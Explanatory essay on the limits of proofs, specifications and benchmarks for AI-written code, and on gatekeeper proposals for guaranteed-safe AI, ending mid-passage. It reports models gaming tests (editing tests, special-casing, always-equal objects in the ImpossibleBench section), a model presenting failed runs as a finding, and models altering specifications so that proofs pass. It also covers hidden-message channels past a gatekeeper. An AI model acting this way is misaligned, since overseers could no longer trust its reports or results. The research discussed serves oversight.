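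During the project, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. These bugs are probably the most straightforward evidence of the project's value. As Keles points out, testing produces claims that a bug exists, which a person can confirm from a bug report, whereas a proof is a claim about every case. To rely on the proof, a person has to understand the definitions behind it.

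Working on binaries made the trusted base smaller. Keles explains that a proof about source code needs a separate model of each programming language and depends on the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Compilers have many bugs. A proof about the binary needs only a model of the machine, whatever language the programmer used. Keles still considers the remaining trusted base huge, since it includes the models of the processor and of how Linux runs a process.

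The binaries were for RISC-V, a processor design that few ordinary laptops or phones use. When somebody compiles the same library for a laptop, the result is a different binary. The laptop's owner must either trust that the two behave alike or wait for another proof. The proofs also leave out several things that happen on real computers:

- In a program with several threads, two parts run at once and can interfere with each other.
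- With dynamic linking, a program loads some of its code when it starts, so the code that runs may differ from the code in the proof.
- Real hardware can behave abnormally, for example when a stored bit flips.

The theorem's main weakness as a substitute for security is that it requires little of the output. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy it, unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the result. The theorem also covers only the functions that the entry point uses.

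Claude proved more demanding properties for two other programs. It proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to RFC 1950, the format's public standard. The useless library would not conform. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. That description could have been wrong, so testing was still useful. On more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, the new interpreter and CPython gave the same result 99.95% of the time. The remaining 0.05%, about 850 programs, were known edge cases.

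### Bugs that do not cause a crash

Fuzz tests are easy to turn into theorems because a crash is a fault in almost any program. In software testing, an *oracle* is a procedure that decides whether a program behaved correctly on a given run. Crash detection is an oracle that requires no knowledge of the program's purpose, but many faults have no such oracle. If the charity's mailing program kept sending the newsletter to people who had unsubscribed, but never crashed or misused memory, a fuzzer would report nothing and a proof that the program never crashes would succeed.

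Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines *logic bugs*, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best. The work covered both historical bugs and previously unknown ones.

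The result suggests that a capable model can infer some of the unwritten rules from the code and its context. But the model can make mistakes, so if it finds no logic bugs, that is only weak evidence that the program has none. To prove that there are none, somebody would have to write down each rule that matters.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google used AI agents to prove properties of the unmodified machine code in the reference library of Signal, the encrypted messaging service. The properties include two that code could violate without ever crashing. One is *forward secrecy*, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read past messages. The other is *post-compromise security*, which means that the conversation becomes secure again some time after a theft.

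The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and definitions of what the processor's instructions do, so there are about 250 lines of proof for each line that people must get right. An AI agent helped write the specifications under human guidance, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean checked it against the approved specifications. Reading 26,000 lines closely is still a lot of work for a reviewer, but it is far more feasible than reading the whole proof.

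### When an AI writes the specification

The approval step matters because a model that controls both the proof and the specification can pass verification by changing the specification. Fan and colleagues gave language models 303 functions written in C and asked for the annotations that the verifier VeriFast needs. A function's *contract* consists of a *precondition*, which states what must hold when the function starts, and a *postcondition*, which states what must hold when it finishes. The models preserved the intended behaviour of the code in 91% of cases and that of the contract in 92%. In the remaining cases, a successful verification would have proved something other than what the user asked for. Only 31.4% of the functions passed verification. That figure is out of date, since the best model tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, but newer models can still alter a contract if nobody fixes it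 in advance.

People write weak contracts too. Fan and colleagues illustrate VeriFast with a function that adds a value to the end of a list. Its contract requires the function to take a list without loops and return one without loops. Verifying the function's 16 lines of code takes 34 lines of annotation. But the contract doesn't mention the new value, so a function that returned the original list unchanged would also satisfy it.

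Another difficulty is that when an AI writes a model of a program and proves things about the model, the proofs apply to the real program only if the model is accurate. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which the head of Anthropic's coding tool had Claude describe some of the company's code in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of proposed changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider this an excellent way to find bugs, because writing a formal description makes assumptions explicit. They don't think it shows whether the code is correct.

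Informal safeguards used to catch some of these problems. Keles recalls that when researchers announced a verified compiler or operating system, others assumed that the proved properties were not trivial, since the work took years and the researchers' reputations depended on it. Outsiders also reviewed the results and built on them, and found bugs despite the proofs. AI has increased the volume of verified software far beyond what that small community can review. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the proved properties instead.

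### Verified programs that return the wrong answer

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a verifier's acceptance can leave unchecked. It separates three questions about an AI-written program with a proof: whether the verifier accepts it, whether the proof refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures what the user wanted.

One example is a function that should return the largest number in a list but returns 0 for [5, 3, 7]. If the function has no postcondition, Dafny accepts it, because Dafny only has to prove things like that the function finishes. A good specification may exist in another file, but nothing connects it to the proof.

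Now suppose the function does have a postcondition, which refers to a specification named MaxCorrect. The name is reassuring, but MaxCorrect requires only that the result be at least 0. Since 0 ≥ 0, Dafny again verifies the function. A correct specification needs two conditions, that the result is in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. Each condition alone lets some wrong answers through:

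| Postcondition for [5, 3, 7] | 0 | 3 | 7 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Result is at least 0 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Result is in the list | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| No number in the list exceeds the result | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Both of the last two conditions | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

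To find out how often proofs lack a connection to a specification, Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system that generates programs by way of Dafny, using Claude Opus 4.7. They ran it on three sets of short programming problems. They checked each program that Dafny accepted for *binding*, which means that at least one postcondition refers to a named part of the specification. This check takes less than a hundredth of a second.

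| Problem set | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs with a bound postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The 99.1% acceptance rate on HumanEval therefore provides almost no evidence of whether the programs solve the problems. The earlier system's instructions included an example that listed expected results instead of a postcondition, and the model probably copied its form. Dafny assumes these results during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues think the system works as designed and that the mistake is using the acceptance rate to summarise it.

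They also caution that a missing reference does not prove that a specification is empty. A function that doubles a number might have the postcondition "the result equals 2 × x" written directly in the code, which is complete but fails the binding check because it names nothing in the separate specification. A postcondition can also pass the check by naming a specification that is true of every output. Binding is therefore a proxy, and the 1.9% should not be read as the share of meaningful proofs. The stronger evidence is that 94.7% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition at all.

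Vempaty and colleagues' own system rejects any proof that is not bound. They used it to produce Rust programs, then ran the fully verified ones on tests withheld from the system. On one problem set, 124 of 1,080 programs (11.48%) failed, and on the other, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed. Weak specifications are one plausible cause, but failures could also come from the translation into Rust or from mistakes in the tests, and the experiment does not distinguish between these.

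A more direct check on a specification is to turn its postcondition into a small program and see whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. For the list [5, 3, 7], the condition "at least 0" would accept the wrong answer 0. Vempaty and colleagues applied this check, along with one on preconditions, to the 1,316 programs on the second problem set that were verified and had passed the unseen tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed both checks. A program can therefore pass every test while its specification is inadequate, in which case the proof adds little to the tests. The proof covers every input, but this check on the specification still depends on examples, so it cannot detect a missing requirement that none of them involves.

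### Formal statements in mathematics

Mathematicians who use proof checkers divide the work in the same way. The checker verifies whether the proof is valid, and people must judge whether the formal statement is the one they meant. That judgment can be very easy or very hard, depending on how much the statement presupposes.

The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is among the easier ones to check. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took experts months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, produced the first complete computer-checked proof. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. A reader who wants to know what Claude proved can ignore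 nearly all of this, because the final statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, and a badly chosen definition in the middle of the proof cannot change its meaning.

Even a short statement must be written carefully. If somebody wrote the condition on n as "greater than 2 and less than 3", no whole number would meet it, and the theorem would be trivially true. Some mistakes are harder to spot because proof checkers have their own conventions. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 when both are natural numbers, so a familiar formula may not have its usual meaning.

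OpenAI's October 2026 result on Yang–Mills theory required much more judgment. Its AI-written, computer-checked proof establishes that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. To state that claim formally, somebody has to define "quantum field theory", and no checker can compare the definition with what physicists mean by the term. If the definition were too weak, the proof would still be valid, but physicists would not have the result they wanted.

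A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The theorem covers half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. It does not cover the other half, which concerns the *mass gap* (a minimum energy above that of empty space), and checking the proof by computer cannot change that. The committee also complained in its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests, a problem that a proof checker could not have detected.

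## The proposal to prove that an AI system's effects are safe

Machine-checked proofs about software cover what a program does inside a computer, and some researchers want to extend them to an AI system's effects on the outside world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, much as aircraft makers must meet strict certification standards. They consider testing inadequate for this, pointing out that users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

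The design has three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* has to establish that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model. No output takes effect until the verifier approves it. This *gatekeeper* resembles the gates on tool calls, but it checks predicted consequences as well as actions.

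### What the guarantee states

In a simple form, the guarantee is an inequality:

for every M in W, P_M(H within n steps | S) ≤ δ

S is the AI together with the hardware and software around it. W is a set of world models, and P_M is the probability that a model M in W assigns to an event. H is the event that the system violates the safety specification, n is the period the guarantee covers, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of a violation.

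Each M has to predict the consequences of any output of S in enough detail to determine whether H occurs, but it can omit effects that have no bearing on H. W contains several models because some uncertainties have no agreed probability. For example, if engineers cannot tell whether a pump fails once in 100 days or once in 1,000, W needs a model for each rate, and the bound has to hold for the worse one. W can represent people's behaviour in the same way, as a set of things they might do, without predicting which they will choose.

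Choosing H and δ means judging which harms matter and how much risk is tolerable. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave that judgement to collective deliberation. They also require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that it faces no pressure to keep pursuing a higher score.

The world model is the main addition to a containment proof like Moon and Varshney's, which covers only the actions an agent emits. A transfer of £500 is the same action whether it pays a bill or goes to a thief, so a specification that distinguishes the two has to refer to something beyond the transfer.

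The real world may differ from every model in W. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for this in a simple case. Suppose the verifier has proved that the system never violates the specification in the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37% if ε is 1 in 1,000 and about 99.9% if ε is 1 in a million.

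Estimates of ε have to come from evidence about the world, not from the proof. If the only evidence is a record of correct predictions, the rule of three applies again, and showing with 95% confidence that ε is at most one in a million would take about three million independent steps without an error. The proof therefore closes the coverage gap for the system but leaves one for the model. Well-tested scientific theory can justify more confidence than a record of predictions alone, so the approach suits a power circuit, where such theory is available, better than a conversation.

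### Levels for each component

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they succeeded. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Low | Intermediate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law |
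| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a calculation that would cover every case if it ran forever | 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

At level 0, the component is not used. Level 5 for world models also has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. According to the paper, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, a calculation can be stopped early and still show how much it has not covered. Level 10 for verifiers also requires a proof short enough for people to read.

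A high level in one component does not make up for a low level in another. The no-crash proofs for software libraries would have a verifier at level 9 but a specification at about level 3. A level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator would be rigorous, but nobody would understand the simulator. The scale also doesn't measure feasibility. Level 7 for specifications is the target property written out in full, and it's unclear how anyone would write it.

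### A DNA synthesizer as an example

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed guarantees for particular machines in their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems*. One of their examples is a DNA synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA to order, with a proof that it cannot make certain pathogens. Omohundro describes the mechanism in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A biosafety board draws up a list L of permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper between the AI and the machine refuses everything else. The proved property would be:

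for every order x, the machine makes x only if x is in L

This is a safety property in Schneider's sense, so the gatekeeper can enforce it whatever the AI does. But people want to ensure that nobody can use the machine's products to cause great harm. The property ensures this only if the listed items are harmless however people use or combine them. If the board lists a dangerous item by mistake, the proof remains valid and the machine makes the item.

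The physical machine also has to match the one in the proof. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal whom Ammann quotes, asks how a buyer could rule out a hidden backdoor or a manufacturing defect. Ammann proposes tying the proof to the device by cryptographic authentication and using tamper-resistant hardware. Omohundro accepts that protection against physical attack requires a model of the device and of the attacker.

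Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more ambitious version without a fixed list, in which an AI would have to verify that each order's risk of harmful applications is below a conservative bound. The theorem would now refer to harm, but only through a world model that relates molecular structure to disease. If that model rated a dangerous order as safe, the verifier would correctly prove that the machine may fill it. The model would replace the board's judgement about each item, and an error in the model may be harder to see.

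The list has the opposite weakness, because it blocks even harmless orders if the board has not considered them, just as the charity's address rule excluded the teacher. A research laboratory that often designs new sequences would either wait for the board or press it to approve faster.

### Whether a world model can be good enough

Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is that a proof can cover only a simplified and uncertain representation of the world. He cites the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the lander would land or that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. He adds that a model of the physical world needs detailed data about the starting conditions, which he expects to be unavailable for most of the threats that matter.

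Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, agrees that the guarantees concern a model. She replies that the model has to be *sound*, meaning that everything it implies is true, but need not be exact. For example, it may imply only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Such a claim can be reliable without complete data, because it covers many possible starting conditions at once.

For example, suppose an AI controls the flow into a water tank that holds 100 units, and engineers believe the inflow can never exceed 10 units per step. A simple backup controller can close the valve, but this takes one step, during which up to 10 more units may arrive. The gatekeeper lets the AI act only when the tank holds 80 units or less. The AI's step then leaves at most 90 units in the tank, and if the backup takes over, the level stops at 100 or below. If the engineers are right about the maximum inflow,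 the tank never overflows, whatever the AI does and even if no one understands how it works.

The design follows the black-box simplex architecture, which Ammann recommends. The verifier checks only that the system will remain in a state from which the backup can recover. Here that means looking two steps ahead, so the verifier does not have to predict the AI's behaviour over months. A series of these short guarantees can protect the tank indefinitely, which also answers Dickson's complaint that any guarantees will be limited to short periods.

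In this example, if a storm adds 15 units in a step, the tank may overflow even though the proof contains no mistake. The engineers could protect against storms by assuming a larger maximum inflow. But if they could guarantee only that the inflow stays below 60, the gatekeeper would never let the AI act, even with an empty tank. And an AI that kept the tank empty and left the town without water would still satisfy the specification.

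Much of the dispute is therefore about whether sound models of important systems would be narrow enough to permit anything useful. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) stresses that he likes formal verification but thinks many papers overstate what it can do. In what appears to be his comment on Ammann's reply, he calls it "risible" to suggest that such models are feasible without being vacuous, describes the whole proposal as vaporware, and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter thinks this is unfair to a research programme that was less than a year old and had not promised any large projects by then.

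Ammann illustrates a good simplification with a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The engineers represented the contact between the soft rubber and the ball with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. But Ammann notes that the simplification had no certified limit on its error. The example is therefore evidence that simple models can be useful, not that anyone can guarantee their accuracy.

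Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible if an AI could reliably carry out a complicated plan against humanity, because such an AI would have to predict the world well. That may be right about the AI's own model, but the overseer needs a model that people can audit. In the same paper, they doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable. Treating people's behaviour as a set of possibilities keeps the model readable, but widens it in the way that excluded the AI in the tank example.

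Their more persuasive reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators and outside experts could then challenge a particular number, such as the maximum inflow of 10 units. Test results often leave it unclear what the developer has assumed about future use. But auditors can dispute a stated assumption more easily than they can notice a missing one. For example, the designers of the Thule radar system did not list "the moon will not rise" as an assumption for others to question.

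A runtime monitor can catch some of the model's omissions by comparing its predictions with observations, and can switch to the backup when they diverge. A comment apparently written by Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but calls it pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. That seems too strong, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. Monitoring helps only if the divergence becomes visible before the harm does.

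Dickson also objects that advocates promise failure rates of zero for systems in the physical world. Ammann calls this a false choice between certainty and guesswork. A proof may show that two subsystems never run at once, or that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. A weaker kind of proof shows only that an estimate would become correct with unlimited computation. Today's estimate could still miss a whole class of failures, so reporting it as a proved limit would be a mistake.

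### Designing for verification and choosing the domain

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that nobody can reason formally about the billions of numbers inside a large AI model. Ammann largely agrees, and so does Omohundro for current language models. Neither proposal needs a proof about these numbers, because the gatekeeper checks what the AI produces. Hatfield-Dodds further objects that reality is complicated and partly unknown. Omohundro replies that engineers choose what to build. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that keep a circuit within conditions they understand, so a simplified model predicts its behaviour well.

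Designers can also restrict what the AI communicates. A plan that meets its specification might still carry a hidden message, because the AI can usually choose among many acceptable plans. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI could then only give the one correct answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Another commenter points out that the time the AI takes to answer could also carry information. The one-bit limit therefore holds only if the model of the system includes every channel. Moon and Varshney's proof relies on the same assumption.

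Specifications are harder to design around. Ammann proposes listing the states a system must avoid instead of trying to define everything people value, and using AI to search for cases where a draft specification gives a surprising result. AI is currently weak at translating ordinary language into formal specifications. Dantas and colleagues conclude from their survey that automatic translation usually gets the form right but often the meaning wrong, and that verification built on it risks false assurance.

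These methods are best suited to subjects that people already understand. Ammann recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains, but considers it unpromising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. The hardest complaint to answer in the comment apparently by Hatfield-Dodds is that advocates refer to well-understood, closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but to powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann responds that many narrow applications could add up, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI could do. That is a reasonable case for the work as protection against AI systems, but those systems would still have no guarantee themselves.

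### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave the proposal its largest public trial, a £59 million programme first directed by Dalrymple. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, the original aim in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could produce economic benefits in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Nine teams began work in the applications part of the programme in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of them, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes.

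In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition to choose a team that would have developed specialised AI to write the models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he now expected ordinary commercial progress to supply many of the necessary abilities. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work to open-source tools for modelling and verification.

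It then dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems, although existing projects could finish. The round was meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains that the round was dropped because the plan had assumed developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, and ARIA considers that assumption disproved. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

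The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. ARIA has committed £22 million to eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The funding call, as described in Innovate UK Business Connect's notice *ARIA*, is for the most ambitious security-critical systems that "we can verify today".

That question selects projects partly by whether anyone can check the result, which looks like a retreat towards checkable properties. Dalrymple's reasons for the new focus also suggest a retreat. He wanted results sooner, and feedback comes much faster in information technology than in physical industries. Software also needs the smallest world model, because a proof often doesn't have to model anything beyond the processor.

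Other evidence fits that reading less well. Cybersecurity is itself an important target, because attacks on power grids and water systems do serious harm and AI has made them easier to attempt. The tools programme is still developing mathematics for systems with physical dynamics and unknown probabilities, and the thesis includes a plan to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the methods mature. ARIA's stated reasons do not include world models proving too inaccurate.

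The larger change is that the guarantees were meant in 2024 to govern what powerful AI could do, but in 2026 they mainly protect software from attackers who may be using such AI. The programme has retreated from its original aim, and politics and the speed of AI progress seem to explain more of the retreat than any technical failure. But when ARIA cancelled the second round in physical systems, it also gave up the demonstration requested in a comment apparently by Hatfield-Dodds, so the programme's history is poor evidence either way on whether the original plan would have worked.

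The programme and its critics now largely agree on where errors would go unnoticed. Ammann writes in the thesis that as proof search grows, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must understand and audit. Part of the budget therefore pays for tools that help reviewers notice hidden assumptions and awkward cases. Another part pays for research on how people affected by a system could help decide which risks its specification allows.

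## Test suites and leaderboards as measures of good work

Most software has no formal specification, so nobody can prove it correct. Developers usually judge it by running tests, each of which gives the program an input and compares the output with an expected answer. AI companies use such tests to measure how well their models write software and to train the models.

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, became a standard measure of this kind. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects, each based on a fault that somebody reported and the project's developers later fixed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark grades an attempt:

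1. The model receives the report and the project's code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests.
2. The model submits a change to the code.
3. The grading software applies the change and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. The other passes on the old code and should still pass, as a check that the change has not broken something else.
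4. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

In reinforcement learning, test results can also serve as the reward. The model attempts a problem many times, the tests score each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Developers can do this on a huge scale because nobody has to read the code.

### Wrong code that passes every test

Suppose the charity wants to publish its median gift, the middle amount when the gifts are in order of size. A programmer writes three tests:

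| Gifts | Expected median |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 5, 20, 50 | 20 |
| 10, 10, 25, 40, 100 | 25 |

A model submits this function, which returns whatever is in the middle of the list:

```
def median_gift(gifts):
    return gifts[len(gifts) // 2]
```

The function passes all three tests, but it never sorts the gifts. For gifts of 50, 5 and 20, it returns 5, when the median is 20. The tests miss the mistake because every list in them happens to be sorted already.

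Another function passes without using the amounts at all:

```
def median_gift(gifts):
    return {1: 10, 3: 20, 5: 25}[len(gifts)]
```

This function counts the gifts and returns a stored answer for that number. Writing code to fit particular tests like this is called *special-casing*. If the programmer added 50, 5 and 20 as a fourth test, the first function would fail, but this one would still pass because it returns 20 for any three gifts.

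Goodhart's law can operate within a training run. Suppose a model in training makes 1,000 attempts at a hard problem, solving it properly 20 times and special-casing the tests 60 times. All 80 of these attempts pass the tests and receive the same reward, so three quarters of the attempts that training reinforces are special-casing.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

Tests can also fail correct code. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems.

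In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests passed only solutions written in a particular way. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a model that fixes the fault but chooses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for work that was not included in the description. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

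OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, but it still represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%, and the best score had reached 80.9%. Near that limit, a model can improve its score mainly by guessing or recalling details that the descriptions leave out.

The problems come from public projects, and developers train models on public code, so some models had already learned details of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it. OpenAI then used a model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three reproduced the original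 fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. By then, leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some tests were too strict, but for 9.4% of the tasks the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

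Such faults are common enough that Epoch AI, a research group, reviews benchmarks and labels them. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed". Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in one batch of eight benchmarks, Epoch verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

### Whether people would accept the work

Even a sound set of tests covers only part of what a project's developers want from new code. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with human judgement. The smaller comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that the project could have merged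 (added to its code) without changes.

Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests. One of the four still had a fault in its main function, three had inadequate documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The passing code was still useful, since METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing attempt, while the original developers took 1.3 hours on average to do a whole task.

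METR (2026) followed this with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 problems, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which changes were AI-written. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR treated a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. A model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would therefore score 50%.

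After this correction, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were rejected over style or the project's conventions, but others did not fix the fault or broke something else.

The maintainers also looked at changes that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only one of the 27 problems. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but the sample is small and includes older models whose code may have been wrong more often.

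METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work, because they had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a change after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates may also be out of date. It is also unclear whether the gap is widening. Acceptance rates rose more slowly than test scores across all five models, but the difference was not statistically significant among the models that led the field at release.

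Epoch AI tested newer models by trying to automate its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on these tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

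Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain the percentages in *We tried to automate Epoch*, their account of the previous round. A score of 65% means that the output met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected or revised every such piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models under study. This work would have passed an automatic check that the experiment had run and produced a report.

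The trial is small, with 11 tasks in the October round, all from one organisation. Epoch also removed a chart-drawing task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. This selection partly explains why every model failed every remaining task.

### Impossible tasks that reveal cheating

A passing result alone does not show whether a model solved the problem or found a way around the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by altering the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by departing from the instructions. In one task, the instructions imply that the answer is 2, but the altered test expects 3.

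In some tasks the researchers altered a single expected answer, and in others they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They confirmed that both the original human fix and an empty change failed the altered SWE-bench tests. In the main experiments, the models could see and edit the tests, but the researchers told them to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

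GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, which consists of short, self-contained problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one altered answer. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also used special-casing and two less obvious methods. They wrote objects that pass any equality check, or counted a test's calls to a function so that the function could return different answers for the same input.

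Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on the LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests. The loosest version told the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, so passing them might reflect a reasonable guess about which instruction mattered more. But the rate also exceeded 85% under a version that did not mention passing the tests, which is harder to excuse.

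These figures show what a model does when it cannot succeed honestly, as when a problem is too hard for it. They do not estimate how often models cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. All eight models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

### Picking the best of many variants

Some leaderboards use people's votes instead of fixed tests. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical procedure turns the votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

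*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few favoured companies test several models in private and publish only the score of the model they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. This can raise a published score even if the models are all equally good, because each score depends partly on chance.

Suppose that every variant has the same true level μ, and that each measured score has a standard error s (the typical size of its random error). The score of variant i is then

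score_i = μ + s × z_i

where z_i is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. If a company tests n variants and publishes the highest score, it publishes μ plus s times the largest of n draws. The average size of that largest draw grows with n:

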